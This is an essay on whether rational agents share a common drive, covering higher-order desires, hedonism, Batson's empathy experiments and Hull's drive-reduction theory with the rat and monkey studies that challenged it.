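# Whether Rational Agents Share a Common Drive, and Why Shared Higher-Order Desires Leave Their Goals Divided

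## The question and its terms

Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether one motive underlies everything people do. Their candidates include happiness, relief from need, the satisfaction of desire and the wish to understand oneself. Those who proposed these motives accepted that people pursue very different things, but claimed that the differences rest on something common. This claim raises a second, harder question, which is whether sharing such a motive would give people, or any other agents, a shared goal.

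Suppose Ann and Ben share a room. Ann wants it at 18 °C, Ben wants it at 24 °C, and each also wants their own desires to be satisfied. They do not share a desire about the temperature. Both can truthfully say "I want to get what I want", but agreeing on that sentence does not resolve their conflict over the temperature. Whether the sentence expresses one desire or two depends on what it takes for two desires to be the same, and explaining that requires some vocabulary.

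### Agents and their wants

An agent is anything that acts on its beliefs to bring about what it wants. The definition covers Ann and Ben, and also an owl hunting a vole. The philosopher Petersson describes an agent's actions as the product of "a hierarchy or network of driving forces". A hierarchy might have a single motive at its top, the same one in every agent, while a network need not have a top.

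Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that, on the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The reference to belief excludes dispositions such as stuttering, which a person can have without wanting to stutter. Rival theories explain desire in terms of pleasure, seeing something as good, or the way a wanted thing keeps drawing one's attention. On the action-based theory, an agent can have a desire without any particular feeling, and even without knowing of it, so a person who looks inward and finds no universal motive has not shown that there is none.

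Most theories also take the object of a desire to be a state of affairs. Someone who "wants tea" wants something more exact, such as to drink a cup of it fairly soon, and would not be satisfied by owning a cup and leaving it undrunk. Two agents want the same state of affairs only if the same outcomes would satisfy them both. Ann and Ben can therefore both want "a comfortable room" without wanting the same state of affairs, because the room that satisfies Ann is too cold for Ben.

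An object-level desire is a desire for a particular state of affairs, such as a warm room or a child's recovery. A meta-level desire has an object that one can specify only by referring to the agent's other desires or values, such as the desire that whatever one wants should come about. Ann's wish for a temperature of 18 °C is object-level, while her wish to have her wants satisfied is meta-level and concerns the temperature only because she has a preference about it.

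Another distinction, independent of this one, is between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final one. If Ann wants 18 °C only because she sleeps better in the cold, the temperature is an instrumental goal, and a good mattress might settle the quarrel by helping her sleep in a warmer room. A desire can be both final and instrumental, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would worry otherwise.

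When Ann wants her room at 18 °C and gets it, the cold room is itself a case of her getting what she wants. It is not a means that causes her to get what she wants later, so her desire for it is not instrumental to the larger desire. Philosophers call a desire a realizer desire when its object would count as an instance of a further end. If the desire to have one's desires satisfied underlies all the others, the others look more like realizer desires than instrumental ones.

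### Getting it and feeling it

The word "satisfied" is also ambiguous. A desire is fulfilled when what the agent wants comes about, whether or not the agent knows or feels it. Felt satisfaction is the pleasure or relief an agent has on getting, or seeming to get, what it wants. Suppose Ann wants the room at 18, and a broken thermostat reads 18 while the room is at 24. She relaxes when she sees the reading, so she has felt satisfaction without fulfilment. If the room drops to 18 after she has fallen asleep, her desire is fulfilled but she feels nothing.

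Philosophers of well-being use starker versions. A person tricked into believing that she has won an Olympic gold medal has all the pleasant feelings of a winner but has not got what she wanted. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* discusses the reverse case, Derek Parfit's example of a stranger on a train. I meet a man who doctors believe has a fatal disease, and I strongly want him to recover. He does, but I never see him again or learn of his recovery. My desire is fulfilled, yet Parfit found it implausible that this makes my life go better.

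People also use the word in a third sense. *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw, 2020) distinguishes a desire's coming true from its ending in the normal way, as hunger ends through eating. Suppose Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway so as not to offend his host. What he wanted came true, but the desire was already gone, so eating could not end it. A man with an insatiable hunger eats, just as he wants to, but his hunger continues. Not every way of ending a desire satisfies it. Wittgenstein remarked, against Bertrand Russell, that if I want an apple and someone punches me in the stomach so that I lose my appetite, it does not follow that I wanted the punch.

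A theory on which all behaviour aims to quiet desire has to explain why the punch in the joke, or a pill that erases desires, is not as good as the apple. Ann, for example, could end her trouble by ceasing to care about temperature. That might be a good solution if she wants only to end her discomfort, but it would not give her what she wants if she wants a temperature of 18 °C.

### Wanting to want

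Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the best-known work on desires about desires, has a narrower subject than Ann's general wish. Frankfurt called a desire to do or not to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a second-order desire. If someone wants a certain desire to be the one that actually moves her to act, he called that a second-order volition. He thought that having such volitions is what makes a creature a person.

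Frankfurt illustrated this with two drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and always give in. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. The other may have the same two conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt called him a wanton. A wanton need not be stupid or impulsive, and this one may reason carefully about how to get the drug.

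The general wish to have one's desires satisfied seems to offer the unwilling addict very little guidance. Frankfurt himself observed that whether the man takes the drug or refrains, he acts to satisfy a desire of his own. His second-order volition favors refraining, whereas either result partly satisfies the general wish. One could fairly reply that the general wish covers *all* his wants, including the volition, so refraining satisfies more of them. But then refraining comes out ahead because of the volition, which the general wish merely counts among his other wants. Nothing in the account would stop the wanton from having the general wish too.

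A person can even want to have a desire and want it to go unsatisfied. Frankfurt imagined a physician who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. The physician wants to have the craving but has no wish to take the drug, and he may prudently arrange things so that he cannot act on the craving if it comes. His attitude is intelligible, which it would not be if wanting a desire always included wanting to satisfy it.

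Frankfurt describes a case closer to the general wish in a footnote. A admires B so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves B, without knowing what B wants. Frankfurt set this case aside as non-standard. But as with "may I get whatever I want", the object of the wish is unspecified until somebody's other desires determine it. The admirer's wish is about what should move him, while Ann's is about how the world should turn out.

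Second-order desires are unlikely to be the foundation of motivation, because many of them are instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of someone trying to sleep who wants to yell at a drunken reveller outside, but wants not to act on that desire because he doesn't want rocks thrown at his window. His second-order desire serves an ordinary first-order desire to protect his window.

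### What "rational" adds

Claims about a common drive are often about *rational* agents, and "rational" has a thin and a thick sense. In the thin sense, an agent is rational if its beliefs and preferences are consistent and it takes what it believes to be effective means to its ends. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes. A woman is irrational in this sense if she intends to buy groceries today and believes she must get on her bike now to do it, but does not intend to get on her bike. We can tell this without knowing whether the shopping is worth doing. Similarly, a socialist and an anarchist can agree that it is incoherent to believe both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is fine, while disagreeing about which belief to give up.

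Even thin rationality is a demanding standard. In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), people chose between two bets of nearly equal expected value, then bid for each separately, and often bid more for the bet they had turned down. But the thin standard doesn't limit what an agent may want. In an example the encyclopedia adapts from Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but it would be absurd to infer that Jo therefore has a good reason to pick up the cleaver, since dropping the plan would restore coherence just as well.

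A rational agent in the thick sense also responds to reasons that hold for everyone. Philosophers call these normative reasons, which Parfit (2001) describes as facts that count in favour of believing or doing something, such as the fact that calling an ambulance might save a life. Normative reasons can differ from what moves a person. Someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motive for jumping but no normative reason to do it. If he has not noticed that the canal is frozen, he has a reason not to jump, but it cannot move him because he does not know of it.

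It would be harsh to call him irrational for that ignorance, so many defenders of this kind of rationality count only the reasons that an agent's evidence makes available. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, consider this the most promising approach, though they doubt that anyone has yet made it precise. They also deny that coherence consists in responding to reasons of any kind. Other philosophers, including John Broome, use the word "rational" for coherence alone. This disagreement is partly about labels. But even if Ann and Ben both respond to reasons, they may not respond to the *same* reasons. On the Humean view, an agent's reasons for action depend on its desires, so Ann may have reason to turn the dial down and Ben to turn it up. The thick sense needs the further claim that some reasons apply to both of them whatever they want.

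By the thin standard, neither Ann nor Ben need be making a mistake. Ann prefers 18 to 20 and 20 to 24, Ben has the opposite ranking, and each uses the dial competently. By the thick standard, one of them may be missing something. If Ben's joints ache in the cold, and if pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, Ann falls short of that standard when she gives his pain no weight. Someone who holds that fully rational agents would converge on the same aims and someone who calls this obviously false may simply have different standards in mind.

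### Three claims in one

With these terms in place, "all agents share a drive" comes apart into three claims.

The claim that rational agents share a common drive may be about mechanism, that is, that the same kind of process produces motivation in every agent. The philosophers Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder argue from neuroscience that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of action, pleasure and the other usual signs of desire, though they disagree about whether its activity is pleasure or only causes it. Even if they are right about the common cause, the same process can produce different desires in agents with different histories. On Schroeder's account, the system also creates new desires by association, so a baby who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom comes to want its mother's presence for its own sake, and different babies come to want the presence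 of different mothers.

The claim may instead be about form, meaning that every agent has a desire that fits the same description. Ann and Ben can each truly say, "I want my wants satisfied." Thomas Aquinas made a similar distinction in *Whether all men have the same last end?*, where he wrote that all desire the fulfilment of their perfection, though some look for it in riches and others in pleasure.

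The claim may instead be about the object of the desire, namely that all agents want the same state of affairs. If Ann and Ben have a sick daughter and both want her to recover, they share a desire in this sense. A doctor who fulfils Ann's desire also fulfils Ben's, whereas no thermostat setting satisfies them both.

Even if agents share a mechanism, or their desires have the same form, it does not follow that they want the same state of affairs. A proof has to treat words such as "my" carefully, because their reference changes with the speaker. The mistake is easy to make because a sentence like "everyone wants satisfaction" can express any of these three claims, and a writer can establish it as a claim about form and then use it as a claim about shared goals.

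### What hangs on it

The question matters most in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, gives them authority. Suppose someone responds to a moral demand by saying that nothing he wants gives him a reason to meet it. If reasons depend on desires, as Humeans hold, it is hard to say what mistake he has made. Bernard Williams defended this view by arguing that a reason must be something an agent could act on, and that only a connection with the agent's desires guarantees this. Opponents reply that people have reason to do what is moral regardless of what they want, but they must then explain where such reasons come from.

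If one motive lay beneath all others and nobody could disown it, reasons could depend on desires and still hold for everyone. William James made a related attempt to derive a claim on other people from the mere existence of a demand. The most developed modern version is constitutivism. Katsafanas (2018) explains in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* that a constitutivist defends a norm by arguing that anyone who acts at all is already committed to it. Even sympathetic readers disagree about how inescapable such norms are. Hanson (2025) maintains that a particular kind of escapability is a hallmark of them.

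For any such argument to yield shared goals, every agent must have the motive, and the motive must favour the same outcomes for all of them. These conditions are hard to meet together. A desire for money would meet the second fairly well, at least if everyone wanted the same person to be rich, but many agents have no such desire. "I want to get what I want" is much more likely to be universal, largely because it doesn't favour any particular outcome, such as one room temperature over another.

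## Do people want satisfaction itself?

The simplest candidate for a common drive is satisfaction. On this view, whatever else people want, they ultimately want to satisfy their desires. The English philosopher John Locke came close to this view in Book II, Chapter XXI of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. In the first edition, he assumed, like nearly everyone before him, that the prospect of the greater good moves the will. In the second edition (1694), he argued instead that "uneasiness" moves the will, meaning any pain of the body or disquiet of the mind, including the discomfort of lacking something one wants. He thought that someone who feels no uneasiness carries on as he is.

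Locke argued that seeing the greater good does not determine the will, because people often see the better course and don't take it. You can convince a poor man that plenty is better than poverty, but if he is content with poverty he will do nothing to escape it. A drunkard sees that he is losing his health and his estate, and admits that these matter far more than a glass of wine and some idle chat. Between bouts he resolves to stop, but at the usual hour he misses his companions and his drink, and he goes to the tavern.

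Even if uneasiness drives the drunkard to the tavern, he may go for the wine and company rather than to stop feeling uneasy. Locke's text allows this reading, because he distinguished between the desire for relief from pain and the desire for some absent positive good. Drive-reduction psychologists later explained motivation entirely in terms of relief. Locke wrote that "all that we desire, is only to be happy", and he thought that people can usually suspend a desire while they examine whether its object would really make them happy. On his account, the general desire for happiness operates all the time. But the drunkard and his sober neighbour both have it, so it cannot by itself explain why only one of them goes to the tavern.

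"People want satisfaction" can mean that anyone who acts has, by definition, a desire that the action serves. It can mean that people seek the feeling of satisfaction. Or it can mean that people have a separate desire that their desires be fulfilled, in addition to wanting things like wine, company and health. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

### A desire behind every act

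According to the action-based theory of desire, anyone who acts on purpose has a desire that her action serves, and she satisfies it if she succeeds. No observation could count against this. Joel Feinberg points out in *Psychological Egoism* (1978) that if "satisfaction" means only fulfilment, saying that people get satisfaction whenever they get what they want is like saying that a rose is a rose.

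Feinberg also found that people often confuse whose motive an action comes from with what that motive is for. Every voluntary action comes from the agent's own motive, and some people wrongly infer that every voluntary action is an attempt to get something for oneself. A nurse who sits up all night because she wants her patient to be comfortable is acting on her own desire, but that desire is for the patient's comfort.

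In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over us, from motivated desires, which we arrive at through some other consideration. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, illustrates the second kind with a student who wants to take the law-school admission test because she wants to go to law school and believes she cannot get in without passing it. Whatever explains her wanting to take the test also explains her taking it, so citing her desire to take it adds nothing to the explanation.

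Nagel thought there need not always be an unmotivated desire further back. In an example from Philippa Foot, who endorsed his argument, a man goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. We can say that he wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but according to Nagel, we can say this simply because the thought of tomorrow's hunger moved him. On his view, the desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of the man's acting. It need not be one of the causes, since his belief about tomorrow may have been enough to move him.

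Nagel wanted to show that another person's pain could give someone a reason to help, regardless of what he himself desired. His argument also applies to the supposed common drive. If we attribute a desire for satisfaction to everyone merely because everyone acts, that desire cannot explain why people act, let alone why they do one thing rather than another.

Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, complains that Foot, John McDowell, Jonathan Dancy and others relied heavily on this passage, and he denies that it shows that desires do not cause actions. It is a conceptual truth that every son has or had parents, but his parents were still among the causes of his existence. Likewise, even if acting for the sake of an outcome entails wanting it, the desire may still be a cause of the action.

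Pigden adds that a single act doesn't reveal everything a desire involves. A man who wants to whistle while he works is disposed to whistle, and also to get rid of any chewing gum or gag that stops him. So when we ascribe a desire to someone, we predict what he would do in other circumstances, and we could be wrong.

Pigden seems right about this, and his point makes the claim that a desire lies behind every act more substantial than Nagel allowed. But it does not support the idea of a common drive. Every son has parents, yet no one pair of parents produced all the sons. Similarly, every act may have some desire behind it without one desire being behind them all. The whistler wants to whistle and the shopper wants food, but neither example shows a desire for satisfaction in general.

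Philip Pettit and Michael Smith addressed the same confusion in *Backgrounding Desire* (1990). They accepted that desires help to produce actions, but argued that a desire can do this in the background, without the agent thinking about it. When Ann turns down the thermostat, she is thinking that the room is stuffy, and usually not that she wants cool air and that turning the dial would satisfy this desire.

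Sometimes people do focus on a desire itself. A smoker who is trying to read may find his craving a nuisance and light a cigarette to get rid of it, and he would be just as content if the craving passed by itself. But a father giving his feverish daughter her medicine is thinking about the fever, not about his own wish that it go down. His desire explains what he does, but that doesn't make satisfying it his aim. If the claim that everyone seeks satisfaction is taken as a definition, it is true of every agent, whatever that agent does.

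### Wanting the feeling

The claim that people seek *felt* satisfaction could be false. It belongs to psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain, and want everything else as a means to these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* classifies hedonism as one version of egoism, which also allows for other kinds of self-interest.

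Many people arrive at hedonism by noticing that it usually feels good to get what one wants. Feinberg objects that people often get what they wanted and feel nothing, or feel let down. He adds that even if pleasure always came, that would not show that pleasure was the aim. He borrows a comparison from William James, in which an ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

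Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman and later a bishop, offered what looks like an outright refutation in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that people enjoy eating food, but would not enjoy swallowing a stone, because they have an appetite only for the food. If getting a thing pleases us only because we already wanted it, we must have wanted something other than the pleasure.

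Feinberg applied the same reasoning to a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that selfishness prompts all good deeds when they passed a sow whose piglets were in danger of drowning. He stopped the coach, pulled the piglets out of the mud, and explained that he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg argued that leaving the piglets to drown would not have disturbed Lincoln's peace of mind if he had cared nothing for them.

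Feinberg then imagined Jones, who has no such concerns. Art, scenery, sport, conversation and science all bore him, and other people's misery leaves him unmoved. His only passion is to be happy. Feinberg thought Jones was bound to fail, because people become happy by pursuing other things. Since some people are happy, Feinberg concluded that some people must strongly want things other than happiness.

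Elliott Sober (1992) found a gap in Butler's argument. Butler's premises concern what people want, whereas hedonism is a theory about *why* they want it. A hedonist can agree that I enjoy the food only because I wanted it, and add that I wanted it because I expected to enjoy it. That expectation can come before the desire even though the pleasure itself has to come after.

Lord Kames, an eighteenth-century Scottish jurist, gave a version of the argument that might seem to close this gap. As Tilley (2018) reconstructs it in *Butler's Stone*, nobody can expect gratification from a kind deed until he desires to do it, since without the desire there would be no gratification to expect. Tilley judges this argument unsound too, partly because people can foresee their own desires. A man who isn't hungry may take a long walk before dinner because he expects to want the dinner by the time he sits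 down, and to enjoy it more.

The same reply works for Lincoln and Jones. A hedonist can grant that Lincoln cared about the pigs and say that he cared because caring had generally made his life more pleasant. Jones's case may show that people need other desires to be happy, but not that those desires are ultimate. A man like Jones might not even be miserable. As Tilley notes, a cool breeze or a colourful sunset can please someone who had not wanted it. Feinberg himself distinguishes pleasant sensations, such as sweetness or the warmth of a bath, from the gratification of a desire.

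Feinberg imagined questioning someone who says that people desire only satisfaction. Asked what is being satisfied, this person would say people's desires, and asked what those desires are for, would say satisfaction. The answers never identify anything that could satisfy anyone, so satisfaction cannot be the *only* thing a person wants. It could still be the only thing she wants for its own sake, if she also wants food and company as means to it.

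Tilley finds a smaller use for Butler's argument, which is to show that we can't conclude we wanted pleasure just because getting what we want pleases us. Butler offered another explanation, that the person is pleased because they wanted the thing and got it. This removes a popular reason for believing in hedonism but doesn't prove it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the whole debate, noting that hedonism could still be true even if every argument for it failed.

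Further thought experiments are unlikely to settle the matter. Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them whatever experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, and many say they would refuse. A hedonist can answer that the thought of plugging in distresses them now, and that they refuse in order to avoid it. To make progress, researchers would have to give people an easier way to relieve their distress than doing the apparently unselfish thing.

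### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson designed an experiment of this kind. His empathy-altruism hypothesis holds that empathic concern, an emotion such as sympathy felt for someone in need, produces a desire to benefit that person for their own sake (*Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, National Humanities Center, 2009).

For *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch another young woman, "Elaine", who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. She reacted badly to the first shocks, and the experimenter asked the student whether she would take the remaining ones in Elaine's place.

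The researchers varied empathy by showing each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that gave her values and interests either very like or very unlike the student's own. They varied the ease of escape by telling some students that they would have to watch only the first two of ten trials, and others that they would have to watch all ten. A student who declined to help could leave if escape was easy, but would have to watch eight more trials if it was difficult.

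A student who wants only to relieve her own distress can either help or leave, and leaving hurts less, so she should help mainly when she cannot leave. But a student who wants Elaine's suffering to stop cannot achieve that by leaving, so how easily she can leave should matter little to her. The proportions of students who offered to change places were as follows:

| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
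|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

These figures come from Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies*, except that the 62% printed there for low empathy with difficult escape is corrected to 64%. The other percentages fit groups of eleven, and seven students out of eleven is 64%.

The students with little empathy for Elaine behaved like people seeking relief. Two of eleven helped when they could leave, and seven of eleven when they could not. Among the students with more empathy, ten helped when they could leave and nine when they could not. The groups were so small that this difference, 91% against 82%, is one student. A follow-up in 1983 compared students who felt mainly distress with students who felt mainly empathy. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the distressed students were more likely than the empathic ones to help when escape was difficult.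 Batson's team took this to mean that the distressed students were trying to avoid a feeling they expected to last.

Even if all this is right, the experiment counts against only one selfish motive. A student who leaves the room no longer sees Elaine but may still remember her. An empathic student might help because she expects to feel guilty if she doesn't, or proud of herself if she does. In-Mind's *Altruism* extends this explanation even to soldiers who dive on a grenade to save their comrades. They may have acted to escape anticipated guilt and shame, to win the survivors' admiration, or to gain a reward in an afterlife.

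Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others to cheer themselves up. When his team gave students a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, the empathic students became less willing to help. In 1997 Cialdini's group suggested instead that empathic people come to see part of themselves in the other person, so helping that person is also helping themselves.

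Batson's group tested several of these alternatives. In studies published in 1988, empathic students felt about as pleased when the victim got relief by other means as when they had provided it themselves, which is hard to explain if they wanted the rewards of being a helper. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) dealt with the problem of memory by leading some students to believe they would soon forget what they had witnessed. The empathic ones still tended to help.

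In *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), Batson and Shaw argued that the evidence supported the existence of truly altruistic motives for helping, alongside egoistic ones. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson held that the experiments had ruled out particular egoistic explanations but not egoism itself, and they turned to evolution instead. They argued that a parent who looks after her children only when she expects to feel better for it will sometimes fail to do so, so natural selection would probably have favoured parents who also want their children to do well. A fair reply is that if a hedonist can explain any helpful act by positing a suitable expected feeling, then natural selection could have produced reliable parents who are hedonists.

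Hedonism claims that everyone ultimately wants only their own pleasure, so a single person who wants something else for its own sake would refute it. The studies of empathy make it likely, though not certain, that many such people exist. A hedonist can still point to some feeling that no one has yet controlled for, but hedonists have had to revise their explanations several times to fit the results. Whether everyone ultimately seeks felt satisfaction remains contested, though on balance the evidence is somewhat against it.

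### Wanting one's wants to come true

Suppose people want many things for their own sake, and not all of them are feelings. They might also want their desires to come true. This would be a real meta-level desire, not just a redescription of the others, so it should sometimes lead a person to do something that her other desires would not.

A case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) can test whether people want satisfaction itself, although he devised it to criticise the theory that a life goes better the more desire-fulfilment it contains. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire would become very painful if you did not fulfil it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, so after a year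 you will have had another 365 strong desires and fulfilled them all.

Parfit expected few people to welcome this offer. If people had a powerful desire for fulfilled desires as such, they ought to welcome it, as a stamp collector would welcome a free stamp every morning. The needle and the fear of running out might put some people off, but to someone with that desire, these drawbacks would be small compared with having hundreds of strong desires fulfilled.

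A more modest claim is that people want as few *unfulfilled* desires as possible. The drug does not reduce that number, so we should expect people to be indifferent to it. But suppose a chemist has spent ten years looking for a treatment for her brother's disease and will probably fail. A pill would replace her desire to cure him with a desire to finish the daily crossword, which she can always do. If she wanted above all to have as few unfulfilled desires as possible, she should take it. She would almost certainly refuse, because she wants her brother to get well and the pill makes that less likely.

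Perhaps, then, the general desire concerns only the desires she has now. In that case it gives her a reason to refuse the pill, but her present desires already gave her that reason. A desire for her present desires to be satisfied, each in proportion to its strength, favours exactly the choices they already favour, so nothing she did would reveal whether she had the general desire.

The general desire to get what one wants can affect what people do when they don't yet know what they will want. A traveller pays extra for a ticket she can change, in case she prefers to stay longer. A patient tells her doctors to follow whatever she decides next week. But even such people rarely want all their future desires satisfied. The traveller would not want help satisfying a desire to abandon her children, if she came to have one. And Frankfurt's physician, who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand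 his patients, wants that craving to go unsatisfied.

People who train themselves to want less seem to support the claim better. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised his students to wish for events to happen as they do, rather than ask for them to happen as they wished. Buddhist teachers trace suffering to craving and prescribe training to end the craving. They might think people could learn from Locke's man, who is content with his poverty. A person who takes such advice seems willing to take something like the chemist's pill.

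Someone who gives up craving in order to suffer less wants a felt state, relief from suffering, rather than the fulfilment of desires. The Stoics had a further reason to give up craving, since they held that virtue is the only real good. A Stoic who stops craving wealth is correcting what he sees as a mistake about its value. He would refuse a pill that made him want only to get drunk in a well-stocked cellar, even though he could reliably satisfy that desire. Neither a Stoic nor a Buddhist would want Parfit's drug, since it would create the kind of dependence they are trying to lose.

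People also scale down their desires without training themselves to, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster distinguished this from deliberately shaping one's own character, because it happens without the person's awareness. This adjustment is evidence of a mechanism that reduces frustration, but a person can have such a mechanism without wanting her desires to be easy to satisfy.

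Some people may nonetheless want satisfaction itself. A man who gives up his ambitions to have no unfulfilled desires, and not for peace of mind or virtue, has a separate desire for fulfilment that changes what he does. The chemist would rather keep looking for a cure and fail than succeed at the crossword every day, so she either lacks this desire or has it too weakly to affect her choice.

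## Behaviour as the reduction of internal needs

In the twentieth century, experimental psychologists turned an idea much like Locke's uneasiness into a theory they could test on rats. The theory held that animals act to relieve bodily needs, and that this explains both what sets them moving and which movements they repeat. On this view, agents that pursue very different things are all acting to reduce an internal disturbance.

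Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, gave the idea its most exact form. Beach (1959), in *Clark Leonard Hull*, quotes Hull's conclusion of about 1930 that a moderate number of ordinary equations could express the primary laws of psychology. Hull thought that all the complex behaviour of individuals, and eventually of groups, would follow from those laws and the conditions in which the behaviour occurs. He kept revising his equations until he died in 1952.

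### Need, drive and habit

Hull set out the theory in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). A need is a lack or injury that threatens survival, such as a lack of food. Drive is the motivating state that a need produces. Habit strength measures how firmly an animal has learned to make a certain response to a certain stimulus, such as turning left at a junction in a maze. Suppose a hungry rat happens to turn left and finds food. Eating reduces its hunger, and this reduction strengthens the connection between the junction and the left turn. Hull called this process reinforcement and held that it occurs only when some drive falls.

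The encyclopedia article *Hull, Clark L* explains that Hull tied reinforcement to drive reduction to avoid a circular definition of reward. If a reward is whatever makes animals repeat an action, then saying that animals repeat rewarded actions adds nothing. With drive reduction, an experimenter who makes a rat hungry by withholding food knows that eating will reduce a drive, even before seeing what the rat learns.

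His central formula combined learning and motivation:

excitatory potential = habit strength × drive

An animal responds when its excitatory potential, the strength of its tendency to respond at a given moment, exceeds a threshold. Hull calculated this potential by multiplying habit strength by drive, so a rat that knows the maze perfectly but has no drive stays where it is, and so does a starving rat that has not learned any response. The formula also implies that a hungrier rat should make fewer errors. If a rat's habit strength is 0.8 for the correct turn and 0.5 for the wrong one, the excitatory potential for the correct turn is higher by 0.6 at a drive of 2 and by 3 at a drive of 10.

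In this theory, drive energises behaviour but does not direct it. Hull thought that hunger could power a response the animal had learned when thirsty. To explain how a rat can learn to turn right when hungry and left when thirsty, he supposed that each drive also produces its own internal stimulus, to which the rat can attach a different response. All motivated behaviour therefore shares only the energising factor, and an animal's habits, which vary between animals, determine where it goes.

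Hull's *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* lists his eighteen revised postulates as of November 1949. One gives habit strength after N reinforcements as 1 − 10^(−aN), where the constant a sets the speed of learning. If a is 0.03, habit strength is about 0.50 after ten reinforcements, 0.75 after twenty and 0.87 after thirty, so each reinforcement adds less than the one before. In another postulate, the drive of an animal without food peaks at about 59 hours, then falls as starvation weakens the animal, reaching the threshold for any response at around 100 hours.

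By then Hull had multiplied the original product of drive and habit strength by three more quantities: the intensity of the signal, the amount of the reward and the delay before it arrives. He added the amount because rats speed up or slow down too quickly after an experimenter changes the size of the reward for a slowly growing habit to explain.

The last postulate is that the constants in these equations vary between species, between individuals, and within one individual over time. So even in Hull's own version, all animals share the form of the laws but not the values of the constants.

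### Saccharin, puzzles and electrodes

One way to test Hull's claim that animals learn only when a drive falls is to offer a reward that meets no need. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby gave hungry rats saccharin, which tastes sweet but passes through the body unchanged and provides no nourishment. The rats preferred the saccharin solution to water and learned to run to it in a maze, although drinking it left them just as short of food.

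A defender of Hull could reply that sweetness was a learned reward, as money is for people, because the rats had tasted it with nourishment since they first drank their mothers' milk. But a learned reward should weaken when it repeatedly comes without the thing that gave it value, and the hungry rats kept working for the saccharin. In a later experiment, rats had saccharin on 165 successive days, and their preference for it showed no tendency to decline.

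Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste without nutrition makes animals prefer a food and eat more of it, but reinforces behaviour much less well than taste with calories. Sucrose led animals to work harder over time, but sweetness without calories did not. Sheffield and Roby's result therefore counts against the claim that *only* the relief of a need can reward an animal, but such relief may still be a large part of what makes food rewarding.

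Harry Harlow's monkeys were a harder case, because they worked on puzzles that earned them nothing to eat. In an experiment published with Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer in 1950, four rhesus monkeys had an assembled mechanical puzzle in their cages for twelve days, while four others had the same puzzle already taken apart. Neither group got food or any other reward for handling it. When the researchers tested all eight, the monkeys that had lived with the assembled puzzle were better at undoing it. Hiding food in the puzzle later tended to disrupt the monkeys' performance. In another study that year, Harlow gave two monkeys a six-part puzzle repeatedly for ten hours, and he reported that they were still keen at the start of the tenth hour.

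The third discovery began with a misunderstanding. James Olds saw the title of a talk by Neal Miller, the leading advocate of drive reduction, and briefly thought that Miller was rewarding animals with electrical stimulation of the brain, when in fact he was causing them discomfort. Olds recounts in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that he was soon sitting beside a rat with an electrode in its brain, giving it half a second of current whenever it entered one corner of its enclosure. The rat wandered off but came back sooner each time, and after the third stimulation it stayed in the corner.

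Olds and Peter Milner then let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes a three-hour period in which each press sent current into the electrode and a half-hour period in which presses did nothing. For each period, the experimenters recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. If the share was higher when the current was on, the stimulation was rewarding. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, pressed frequently for long periods.

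Some critics suggested that the current merely excited the rats, so that a large animal in a small box kept hitting a large lever. Others compared the current to a mosquito bite, in which each pulse left an itch that the next one relieved, which would have made self-stimulation a case of drive reduction. Olds's group answered by training rats in a maze with stimulation as the only reward. The rats made fewer errors with each trial, which random excitement would not explain. They also ran without errors on their first trial in the morning, 24 hours after the last stimulation, when any itch should have gone.

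Other rats had 45 minutes a day to press a lever for food, just long enough to stay healthy. When the experimenters added a second lever for brain stimulation, which met no need, the rats gave up food almost entirely and would have starved if the experimenters had not intervened.

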